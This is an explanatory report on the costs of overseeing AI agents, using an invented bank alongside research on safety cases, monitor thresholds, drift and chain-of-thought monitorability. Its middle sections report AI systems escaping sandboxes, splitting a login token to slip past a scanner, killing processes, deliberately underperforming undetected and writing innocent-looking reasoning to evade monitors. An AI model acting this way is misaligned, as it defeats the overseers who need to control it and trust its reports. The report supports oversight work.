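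Red teams can include AI models. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their isolation. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The break-ins through Irregular's test environments show why this restriction is needed. Safe testing requires its own confinement, which adds to the cost.

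### Testing whether people can oversee

An engineer can run a classifier on 3,000 cases overnight under the same conditions. Human reviewers tire, learn from earlier cases and talk to one another, and some are much better than others. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether a company meets the AI Act's human oversight requirements.

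The quickest method is a checklist, with which an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, has been warned about automation bias, and has a stop button. This works much like audits of other products, but an overseer who never notices an error can still pass. The testers who approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had a prompt to read and a way to refuse, so they would have passed a checklist that covered only those two things.

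The other way is an empirical trial, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly. Langer and colleagues expect that such trials will require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a reliable conclusion will often take several studies. A result from one setting may not apply in another, because watching a car for hours and judging loan applications require different skills.

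Suppose the bank wants to know whether a new review screen raises the share of harmful requests that its reviewers catch from 80 to 85 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 900 planted requests for each version of the screen. At 50 a day, the 1,800 planted requests would take 36 days. If each takes half an hour to write, they cost $36,000, not including the cost of designing the trial and analysing the results. The bank would need still more planted requests if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses, because repeated misses by one person reveal little about the others.

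Some duties have no right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. They also point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the company explains afterwards why it was the best one available. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, so how well the combination works is still an open question. For the bank's approval gate, the trial should go ahead even if the checklist finds no problems, since people can still fail when every item is met.

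### Safety cases

The bank now has test results for its monitor, drill records for its stop function and training certificates for its reviewers. None of these alone shows that the agent is safe enough to use. A safety case connects them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The author starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Part of the bank's case might look like this:

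| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No account becomes active without an identity check | Tests of the rule in the gateway | The check itself may accept a forged passport |
| The monitor catches at least 70% of harmful calls | Tests on real and synthetic cases | New kinds of harm, and calls nobody recognised as harmful |
| Staff can halt the agent within a minute | Monthly drills | A tool added since the last drill |
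| All this applies to every instance | A list of instances and a search for others | Another overnight batch job |

The last column is the most useful for a reviewer, who can look there for reasons to reject the case. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It left out companies that build products on those models, so the bank would have to make its own case about account opening, whatever its provider had shown about the model.

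In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express reports that they include attacking the sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, storing records where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to the use of the finished model.

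By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies go further in one respect by asking for independent external auditors, but they too leave the decision to start a run to the organisation's leadership.

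Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method works for advanced AI. An engineer begins by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too small, the argument will omit some risks, and if it is too large, the engineer has to answer for things nobody on the project controls. Long argues that for a highly capable AI system, these steps raise unsolved scientific questions about how agents work.

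In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents got out of the ExploitGym test environment through Artifactory, a package store that engineers could easily have left out when they drew the boundary around the environment.

One reply is to make a smaller claim, such as that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The case for that claim depends on isolation that engineers can attack and measure, and much less on a theory of the model's goals. This helps, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, so even the smaller claim rests on an assumption about undiscovered flaws. Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI alignment researchers have used safety cases, but want to keep the method and rebuild it on better foundations. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but expects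 that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

Older industries have also found that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" to discourage that assumption.

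Long's objection is strongest against claims about what a capable model will choose to do. The bank's case consists mostly of narrower claims about gateways, drills and error rates, and is more likely to fail the way the Nimrod safety case did.

### The price of proof in aviation

Aviation adjusts the amount of proof to the harm that a failure could do. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, sets these numbers of objectives, some of which somebody other than the software's author has to check:

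| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Some objectives take far more work than others, so cost is not proportional to the number of objectives. At level A, for example, engineers must show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision with four conditions needs at least five tests, and an aircraft's software can contain thousands of decisions.

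Reliable public figures for the cost of each level are scarce. The best documented substitute is COCOMO II, a cost model that Boehm and colleagues (2000) fitted to data from 161 software projects of many kinds. In the model, software whose failure could endanger lives takes 26 percent more effort than software whose failure causes moderate, easily recoverable losses, and 54 percent more than software whose failure is only a slight inconvenience. These percentages do not correspond to the levels of DO-178C, and a certified project would also pay for its dealings with the aviation authority.

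The bank can apply such a percentage to the mechanisms that are ordinary software. If a gateway that enforces identity checks and carries out halts would normally cost $100,000, building it to the higher standard might cost about $126,000. The bank could then test every combination of conditions in the identity rule without waiting for a real fraud.

The percentage does not carry over to a monitor built on a language model, because aviation's method depends on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can trace a model's billions of learned numbers this way. Engineers could test every line of the program that runs the model and still not know whether it recognises a harmful call. To find out, they have to test the monitor on examples, and the rule of three determines how many they need. A requirement will therefore usually take the bank less work to prove if it can be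 moved from the monitor to the gateway.

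## Keeping mechanisms working as the system changes

In the bank's three-year budget for its monitor, rework at $20,000 a change costs $720,000, more than building, proof and computing combined. The $20,000 figure is invented, but the bank would need to do the rework because a new model, a new tool, different applicants or a more experienced clerk can each undermine a mechanism that passed all its tests.

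### Technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992 to describe shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argued that machine learning systems are especially prone to it because their behaviour depends on data as well as code. The paper summed up one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines all its inputs, so a change to one can alter the influence of all the others.

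One of their examples, the fixed threshold, applies directly to the bank. Suppose its monitor gives each call a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The provider then releases a model that writes in a slightly different style, which shifts every score by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). If the scores follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Scores with the new model | False alarms a day | Harmful calls missed a day |
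|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 3,390 | 0.4 |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 240 | 2.2 |

Staff would notice the extra alarms within hours. If the scores fell instead, they would probably welcome having fewer alarms while the monitor missed twice as many harmful calls.

Sculley and colleagues suggested having software set thresholds from fresh data. The bank gets enough harmless calls in a day to restore its usual false positive rate of 1 percent. The new threshold would also restore the miss rate if the scores of harmful calls had shifted by the same amount, but the bank would need harmful test cases to check this.

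The 2015 paper did not measure how much work any of this takes, and such measurements are still rare. Researchers have more often measured how model performance declines. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that performance worsened over time in 91 percent of cases. These models were much simpler than a language model, and the figure does not measure the work needed to keep them accurate.

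### What each change breaks

The intervals in this table are suggestions for the invented bank.

| What changes | What may stop working | What the bank redoes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Thresholds, probes, measured error rates | Reset thresholds, obtain new probes, repeat the tests | At every release |
| Tools and permissions | Permission lists, undo actions, the reach of the monitor and the stop | Extend each one and repeat the halt drill | With every new tool |
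| Inputs | Thresholds and test cases | Check the flag rate, add recent cases | Weekly for the rate, quarterly for the cases |
| Users | Approval gates and escalation rules | Review exemptions, retrain staff | Quarterly |

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the provider has to train a new probe for each new model. It can reuse the labelled examples, but must first run them through the new model. Model releases can come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 17 November Epoch AI, a research organisation, had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

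Test sets also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, drops two older tests of resistance to hostile instructions because recent models do too well on them. OpenAI also increased the number of categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks from 6 to 11, and warns that readers should generally not compare scores with those in earlier cards. OpenAI made six changes to the card itself on three dates in September, including a correction to results from a misconfigured health test.

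To compare an old model with a new one, the bank therefore has to run both on the same version of its tests. Writing 3,000 harmful cases costs about $60,000, but running them through the monitor costs $6. Replacing a tenth of the cases at each release to keep them current costs $6,000 per release.

New tools create risks when combined with the tools an agent already has. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and a 21st adds 20 more. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak the file. The provider may not be able to spot such sequences. Anthropic reports that within a year, many of the most sophisticated agent systems went from a single conversation to several agents working together for hours. It also reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' software into one session, so the bank would have to link them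 itself.

Inputs can drift even when the bank changes nothing, so no software release prompts a new test. A country might issue a new passport design, or criminals might learn which forgeries get through and send more of them. Tracking the share of calls flagged each week takes very little work. With 700,000 calls, chance alone moves a 1 percent flag rate by about 0.02 percentage points, so a rise to 1.1 percent would stand out. Somebody would then have to read flagged calls to find out whether the cause was fraud or a new passport design.

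Users also change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. An approval gate would therefore cover about 80 percent of new users' sessions but fewer than 60 percent of experienced users' sessions, even if the software stayed the same. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems, which could be a better use of their attention. The bank should find out whether its own staff are doing this before it sends them for training.

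### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI had to rebuild a set of safeguards because a new model behaved differently from earlier ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, an internal one designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored its behavior.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only on Slack, an internal chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted its results publicly. The weakness had probably been there before, but no earlier model had kept trying long enough to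 find it.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. A check that reviews one action at a time could pass each step, even though nobody would have approved the result.

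OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, where its models had tended to forget them.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory (everything the agent has done so far) and can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm.
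- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI reports that those they missed were all of low severity. At least one of the missed actions seems more serious than that. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, because models act partly at random and the reconstructed settings are imperfect. A replay that triggers no alert could therefore mean that the model did not misbehave that time.

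OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still tuning it to interrupt people less often.

The account leaves out most of what another company would need for a budget. It omits the length of the pause, the number of people who worked on the repairs and the amount of computing the new monitor uses. It also omits the number of replayed cases, the error rates before and after, and the number of needless interruptions. The bank can learn from it what kinds of work to expect, but can't use it to estimate the amount of work.

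The computing cost depends partly on the monitor's design. Suppose the bank's monitor reads each of an application's 50 calls on its own, at a cost proportional to the text it reads. If it instead read everything so far before each call, it would read 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 calls' worth of text, about 25 times as much, and the computing bill would rise from $200 to $5,100 a day. Reading everything so far after every tenth call would cost $600 a day, but a harmful sequence could run for up to ten calls before the monitor checked it. Reusing computation from one reading to the next would reduce both the $5,100 and the $600.

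The amount of extra reading grows with the length of the task. For an agent that makes 5,000 calls in one job, rereading the full history at every call multiplies the text to be read by about 2,500. Long-running agents therefore require the most computation to monitor over the whole trajectory, though they are also the agents that most need it.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI knew why its model had split the token because the explanation appeared in the model's reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor that relies on such text will keep working only if later models still produce it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a "new and fragile" opportunity. The paper's contributors came from several competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the UK AI Security Institute.

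*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two main ways a model's written reasoning could stop being useful for monitoring. The model might reason internally without writing the reasoning out, or it might write in a code that only it understands. Developers would then need another system to extract readable reasoning from the model. Until a working one existed, adjusting the old monitor would not help, and the problem would change from one of implementation effort back to one of technical feasibility.

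#### Measuring it, and paying for it

In its December 2025 study, OpenAI defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It built 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask the monitor which one the model used. A third type checks whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

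The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of positive cases and clears 99 percent of negative cases scores 0.89. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negative ones.

OpenAI found that most models were fairly easy to monitor, and that those that reasoned longer were usually easier. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to do the same work and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax".

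If a more readable alternative to the bank's $1,000-a-day model needed 50 percent more computing, the tax would be about $550,000 over three years, more than twice the cost of building and proving the monitor. If it also failed on an extra 1 percent of applications, staff would process 20 more a day, adding $400 to the daily cost. These percentages are invented. OpenAI's results come from training each model only once and testing capabilities mostly in mathematics, science and coding. They also exclude the extra waiting time, which the bank's applicants would notice.

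A developer that wants to keep reasoning readable has to measure it again for each model. OpenAI made much of its test suite public and added results for several older models to their system cards. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler check from Google DeepMind. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the text contains everything the person would need to reach the same answer. A developer can run this check after any design change. It does not show what happens when a model tries to evade a monitor, so the researchers present it as a complement to tests that do.

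#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra more often leaves its reasoning empty or nearly empty, or omits the evidence a monitor needs. When it reasons at greater length, most of the gap closes, though not in every test.

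Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI gave the models a problem and an unrelated instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered a history question correctly. A model that can do this could also write innocent-looking reasoning for a monitor to read.

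Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their reasoning, and judged the risk to monitoring unlikely to be major at the time. That finding was out of date within months. Anyone designing a monitor that spring could reasonably have relied on it, but should have tested again in September.

The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning text is uncertain. Some experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried about Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once and can do more of the model's work before it writes anything. Several worried more about other companies copying the technique and taking it further than about Astra itself. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain the greater control. It reports that this control increased during reinforcement learning, although its December 2025 study found little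 loss of monitorability in two earlier reinforcement learning runs.

The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. It could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect this. When it had to sabotage OpenAI's services in a test, a sensitive monitor that read its reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production system also decides which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering a top-priority alert. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

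Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. This is partly good news, because in some tests Astra disclosed more about what had influenced its answers. In another test, however, the monitors did better because Astra hid confidential figures in more obvious places. Such monitors still have little evidence to use when a model deliberately underperforms, because it is hard to distinguish a bad result from a sabotaged one by actions alone.

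OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking at alternatives such as monitoring activations, and at training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. It also promises not to accept a further decline beyond "a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot check whether a later model has crossed it.

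OpenAI used more compute to read the reasoning even as it became less informative. Monitoring now covers all tool use by outside customers of Astra, "with significant compute cost". In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also mentioned moving "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems. Neither source gives a figure, and the closest is the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI had estimated for its extended monitoring in August.

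### Approving updates to medical software in advance

Makers of medical software have to convince a regulator that an update is safe. In the United States, a significant change to an AI device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the most common type of submission, the standard fee is over $20,000 and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrained its model every quarter could have an application under review almost all year.

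In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, gives such a plan three parts:

1. A description of the modifications the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
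3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications affect one another.

For example, a company might sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided that the new version catches at least as many strokes as the approved one in a fixed test. The company can release an update without a new submission only if it passes this test. A version that looked for tumours would generally need its own submission, because that is a different use.

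The company still has to do the testing, so the plan mostly reduces waiting and paperwork. It also makes the company choose its pass marks before it knows the results, when it is less tempted to choose convenient ones. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

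The bank could use the same method internally. Its board might approve in advance any new model version that passes the current test set, and any threshold reset within a certain range, but require a new decision before the agent gets access to payments. Such a plan works only for changes somebody has foreseen. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the long-running model's behaviour, so a plan based on those tests would have permitted the model.

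### Drift in hospitals

A change control plan covers what the manufacturer does to the software. It does not stop the patients from changing.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) reports on models built from one year of admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested on the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this, and a hospital that used a fixed threshold, such as a 20 percent risk, would have flagged more and more patients who did not need attention.

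Drift can also be sudden. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 24 American hospitals as the COVID-19 pandemic began. Alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Many more patients had symptoms that resembled sepsis, although the software had not changed.

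In another case, the data that doctors collected changed. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die within months, so that doctors can talk to them about their wishes. During the pandemic, the share of deaths it identified in advance fell by about 7 percentage points. Patients had fewer laboratory tests in that period, which may have left the algorithm with less data.

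Many hospitals do not check for such problems on their own patients. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that about 65 percent of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61 percent had evaluated their models' accuracy on local data and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with better finances were more likely to have done so. Some hospitals may have evaluated their models only once, so the share that monitored them continuously could have been lower. In late 2024, Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

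Published figures for the effort are scarce, but Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) reported spending 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models at Stanford for reliability and fairness. At that rate, auditing 50 models once a year would take a hospital about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of one person's time. An annual audit would also have come too late for the sepsis model, which went wrong within weeks.

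Besides labour, another obstacle is that acting on a model's output can hide whether the output was correct. When a sepsis alert works, doctors treat the patient early and the patient may never develop sepsis, so the alert looks false in the records. A hospital that retrains its model on these records may teach it to stop flagging the patients it helped most. The bank has the same problem if it blocks an application and never finds out whether the passport was forged. It can avoid this by having staff investigate a random sample of blocked applications, though this takes time.

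### Managing the agents

Someone has to reset the thresholds, extend the permission lists and read the alerts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, found that by August 2026 agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour their users worked. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything the agents wrote would have taken half the working week.

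Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers calculated the six-to-one ratio by assuming a 40-hour week for people and adding up running time for agents, including helper agents that work in parallel. The ratio therefore does not show that agents did six times as much useful work.

Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools to see what agents are doing. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Not all of the 22 percent is oversight, because some meta-work is ordinary management, such as setting up an agent and giving it instructions. The figure is also a share of sessions, not of working hours.

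The agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, so a faster model would do little to shorten those sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, describes the figure as 80 percent of delays rather than of session time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar bottleneck in programming, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

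Software does some of the checking. According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform, which screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is at least 21,000 blocks. Reviewing each one for three minutes would occupy six or seven people full-time. Anthropic's figures do not include how many blocks a person reviewed or how many stopped harmless work.

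Anthropic develops the agents it uses and has adopted them unusually fast, so its 22 percent may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic classed about 5 percent of sessions among Claude Code users in general as testing code or directing other agents and automated processes. That category is defined differently, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how far ahead Anthropic is. A bank that starts using agents could record the same thing from the first month by having staff log the hours they spend supervising and correcting them. It could then replace the invented $20,000 in its budget with a measured figure.

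## Deciding how much oversight to pay for

Once the bank knows what a mechanism costs, it can compare that cost with the harm the mechanism prevents. For a monitor, this calculation takes a few minutes, but some of the largest harms are hard to include in it.

### When a monitor pays for itself

Suppose the bank's monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured for its two-stage classifier. It wrongly blocks 400 harmless calls a day and stops about 8.3 of the 10 harmful ones. Computing costs $0.002 per call, or $200 a day. Each false block costs $0.50, mostly for the agent's retry and occasionally for a clerk's time, so the 400 false blocks add another $200 a day. The monitor pays for itself if the average harmful call it stops would have cost more than $400 ÷ 8.3, or about $48.

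The general formula is:

break-even harm = (cost per call + false positive rate × cost per false block) ÷ (share of calls that are harmful × share of those that the monitor stops)

| What changes | Cost per day | Harmful calls stopped per day | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400 | 8.3 | $48 |
| Miss rate of 9% | $400 | 9.1 | $44 |
| Miss rate of 30% | $400 | 7.0 | $57 |
| Ten times as many calls | $4,000 | 83 | $48 |
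| Ten times as many false blocks | $2,200 | 8.3 | $265 |
| A tenth as many harmful calls | $400 | 0.83 | $482 |

Traffic volume doesn't change the break-even point, because the cost and the harm prevented both rise in proportion to traffic. Using a miss rate of 9 or 30 percent, the two ends of the confidence interval from Anthropic's 52 test cases, moves the break-even point by only a few dollars.

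The average harm matters most because it could plausibly be $10 or $10,000. A letter sent to a customer's old address costs little to fix, while an account opened for a fraudster can be very expensive. If the average is $10, the bank loses $317 a day by running the monitor. At $100 the bank gains $430 a day, and at $1,000 it gains $7,900.

Asking the fraud and complaints departments what past mistakes cost would therefore be cheaper and more useful to the bank than measuring the miss rate more precisely. Measuring it to within one percentage point would take about 5,400 test cases, which would cost $108,000 at half an hour each. The result would change the decision only if the average harm were close to $50.

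How strict the monitor should be is a separate calculation. Using Anthropic's first stage alone would stop about one more harmful call a day but also block 8,100 more harmless ones, at a cost of about $3,900 for each additional harmful call stopped. A bank that loses an average of $500 per harmful call should buy the monitor and keep the second stage.

Any further mechanism adds value only by stopping harmful calls that the monitor misses. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty costs $19,200 a day, and the monitor leaves at most 1.7 harmful calls a day for them to catch, so stopping each one would cost at least $11,000.

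### Harms and costs outside the calculation

The $400 a day covers only running costs. Over three years, the bank also pays $250,000 to build and prove the monitor and $720,000 to rework it, adding $886 a day. This raises the break-even harm from $48 to $155 and makes it depend heavily on traffic. A bank with a tenth of the traffic would break even at about $1,100, and one with ten times the traffic at $59.

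Much of the harm may fall on outsiders. Suppose each harmful call costs the bank $30 and costs a stranger $400, perhaps in time spent proving that they never opened an account. If the bank counts only its own losses, the monitor saves $249 a day, which is less than it costs to run. If the bank also counts the stranger's losses, the monitor prevents about $3,600 of harm a day. Fines and compensation can make the bank count those losses, but only if the stranger finds out which bank was responsible.

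An estimate of average harm can easily miss rare catastrophes. If one harmful call in 10,000 causes a $10 million loss, such losses add $1,000 to the average harm per harmful call, about twenty times the original break-even figure. The agent makes 3,650 harmful calls a year, so there is a 69 percent chance that a year's records contain no such loss. A bank that estimated the average from those records would conclude that harmful calls cost fairly little.

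The calculation also assumes a steady ten harmful calls a day. But many banks may use the same model, and one faulty update could make every copy accept the same forged passport on the same morning. Each bank would count only its own losses, even if the police and identity services could not cope with all the cases at once. A monitor built on the same model might share the fault, so its miss rate could be far above 17 percent during such a failure.

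### Four rules for setting the level

Because these harms are so hard to price, regulators and companies often fall back on a rule.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching oversight to an agent's risk tier, with heavy monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loans and much less for one that summarises meetings. They argue that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently drive the decision. But somebody has to assign the tier before anyone knows how the agent will fail, and a company saves money by choosing a low one. The risk can also rise later, for example if the meeting agent is allowed to send email. Supporters can reply that tiers should depend on what an agent can access, which an engineer can check, and that each new tool should trigger a fresh assessment. This would prevent most attempts to save money by choosing a low tier, though a tier can still be wrong if the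 agent fails in a way nobody predicted.

Another is the British test, which requires the bank to keep spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. If the average harm were $20, the monitor would cost 2.4 times the harm it prevents, but the test might well still require it.

The rule includes a margin in favour of safety because estimates of harm tend to be too low, for the reasons above, and because the company making the estimate is often not the one that suffers the harm. The margin partly corrects for both problems. An economist would object that the $400 could prevent more harm somewhere else, which is a serious objection if the estimate of harm is right.

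A fixed minimum, such as the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, requires no estimates. Such rules are easy to check, but they cost a small firm more per customer, and they can be useless in a particular case, since two tired people may confirm the same wrong match. The minimum should therefore be limited to cheap measures that are useful at almost any level of risk. Full logging, for example, would cost the bank about $27,000 over three years, and without it the bank could hardly find out what its harmful calls cost.

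The strictest rule is not to deploy a system if adequate oversight is unaffordable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies a version of this rule to its most capable models. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

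A company that holds back may lose its customers to a less careful competitor, which would make nobody safer. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company. Anthropic similarly calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" of AI development. Without such a mechanism, the rule depends on each company's own judgement. OpenAI's framework does not quantify "sufficiently", and the company's leadership can reject its internal safety group's recommendations.

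### Singapore's guidelines for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, combines several of these rules in its AI risk management guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all types of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and that the extent of an institution's controls should depend on its risk exposure.

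Low-impact uses, such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, need only basic policies, for instance a restriction on entering confidential information. AI that makes credit decisions needs more robust controls, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, so the invented bank's overdraft scoring would need them too. If a bank cannot reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, which is a mild form of the rule against deployment.

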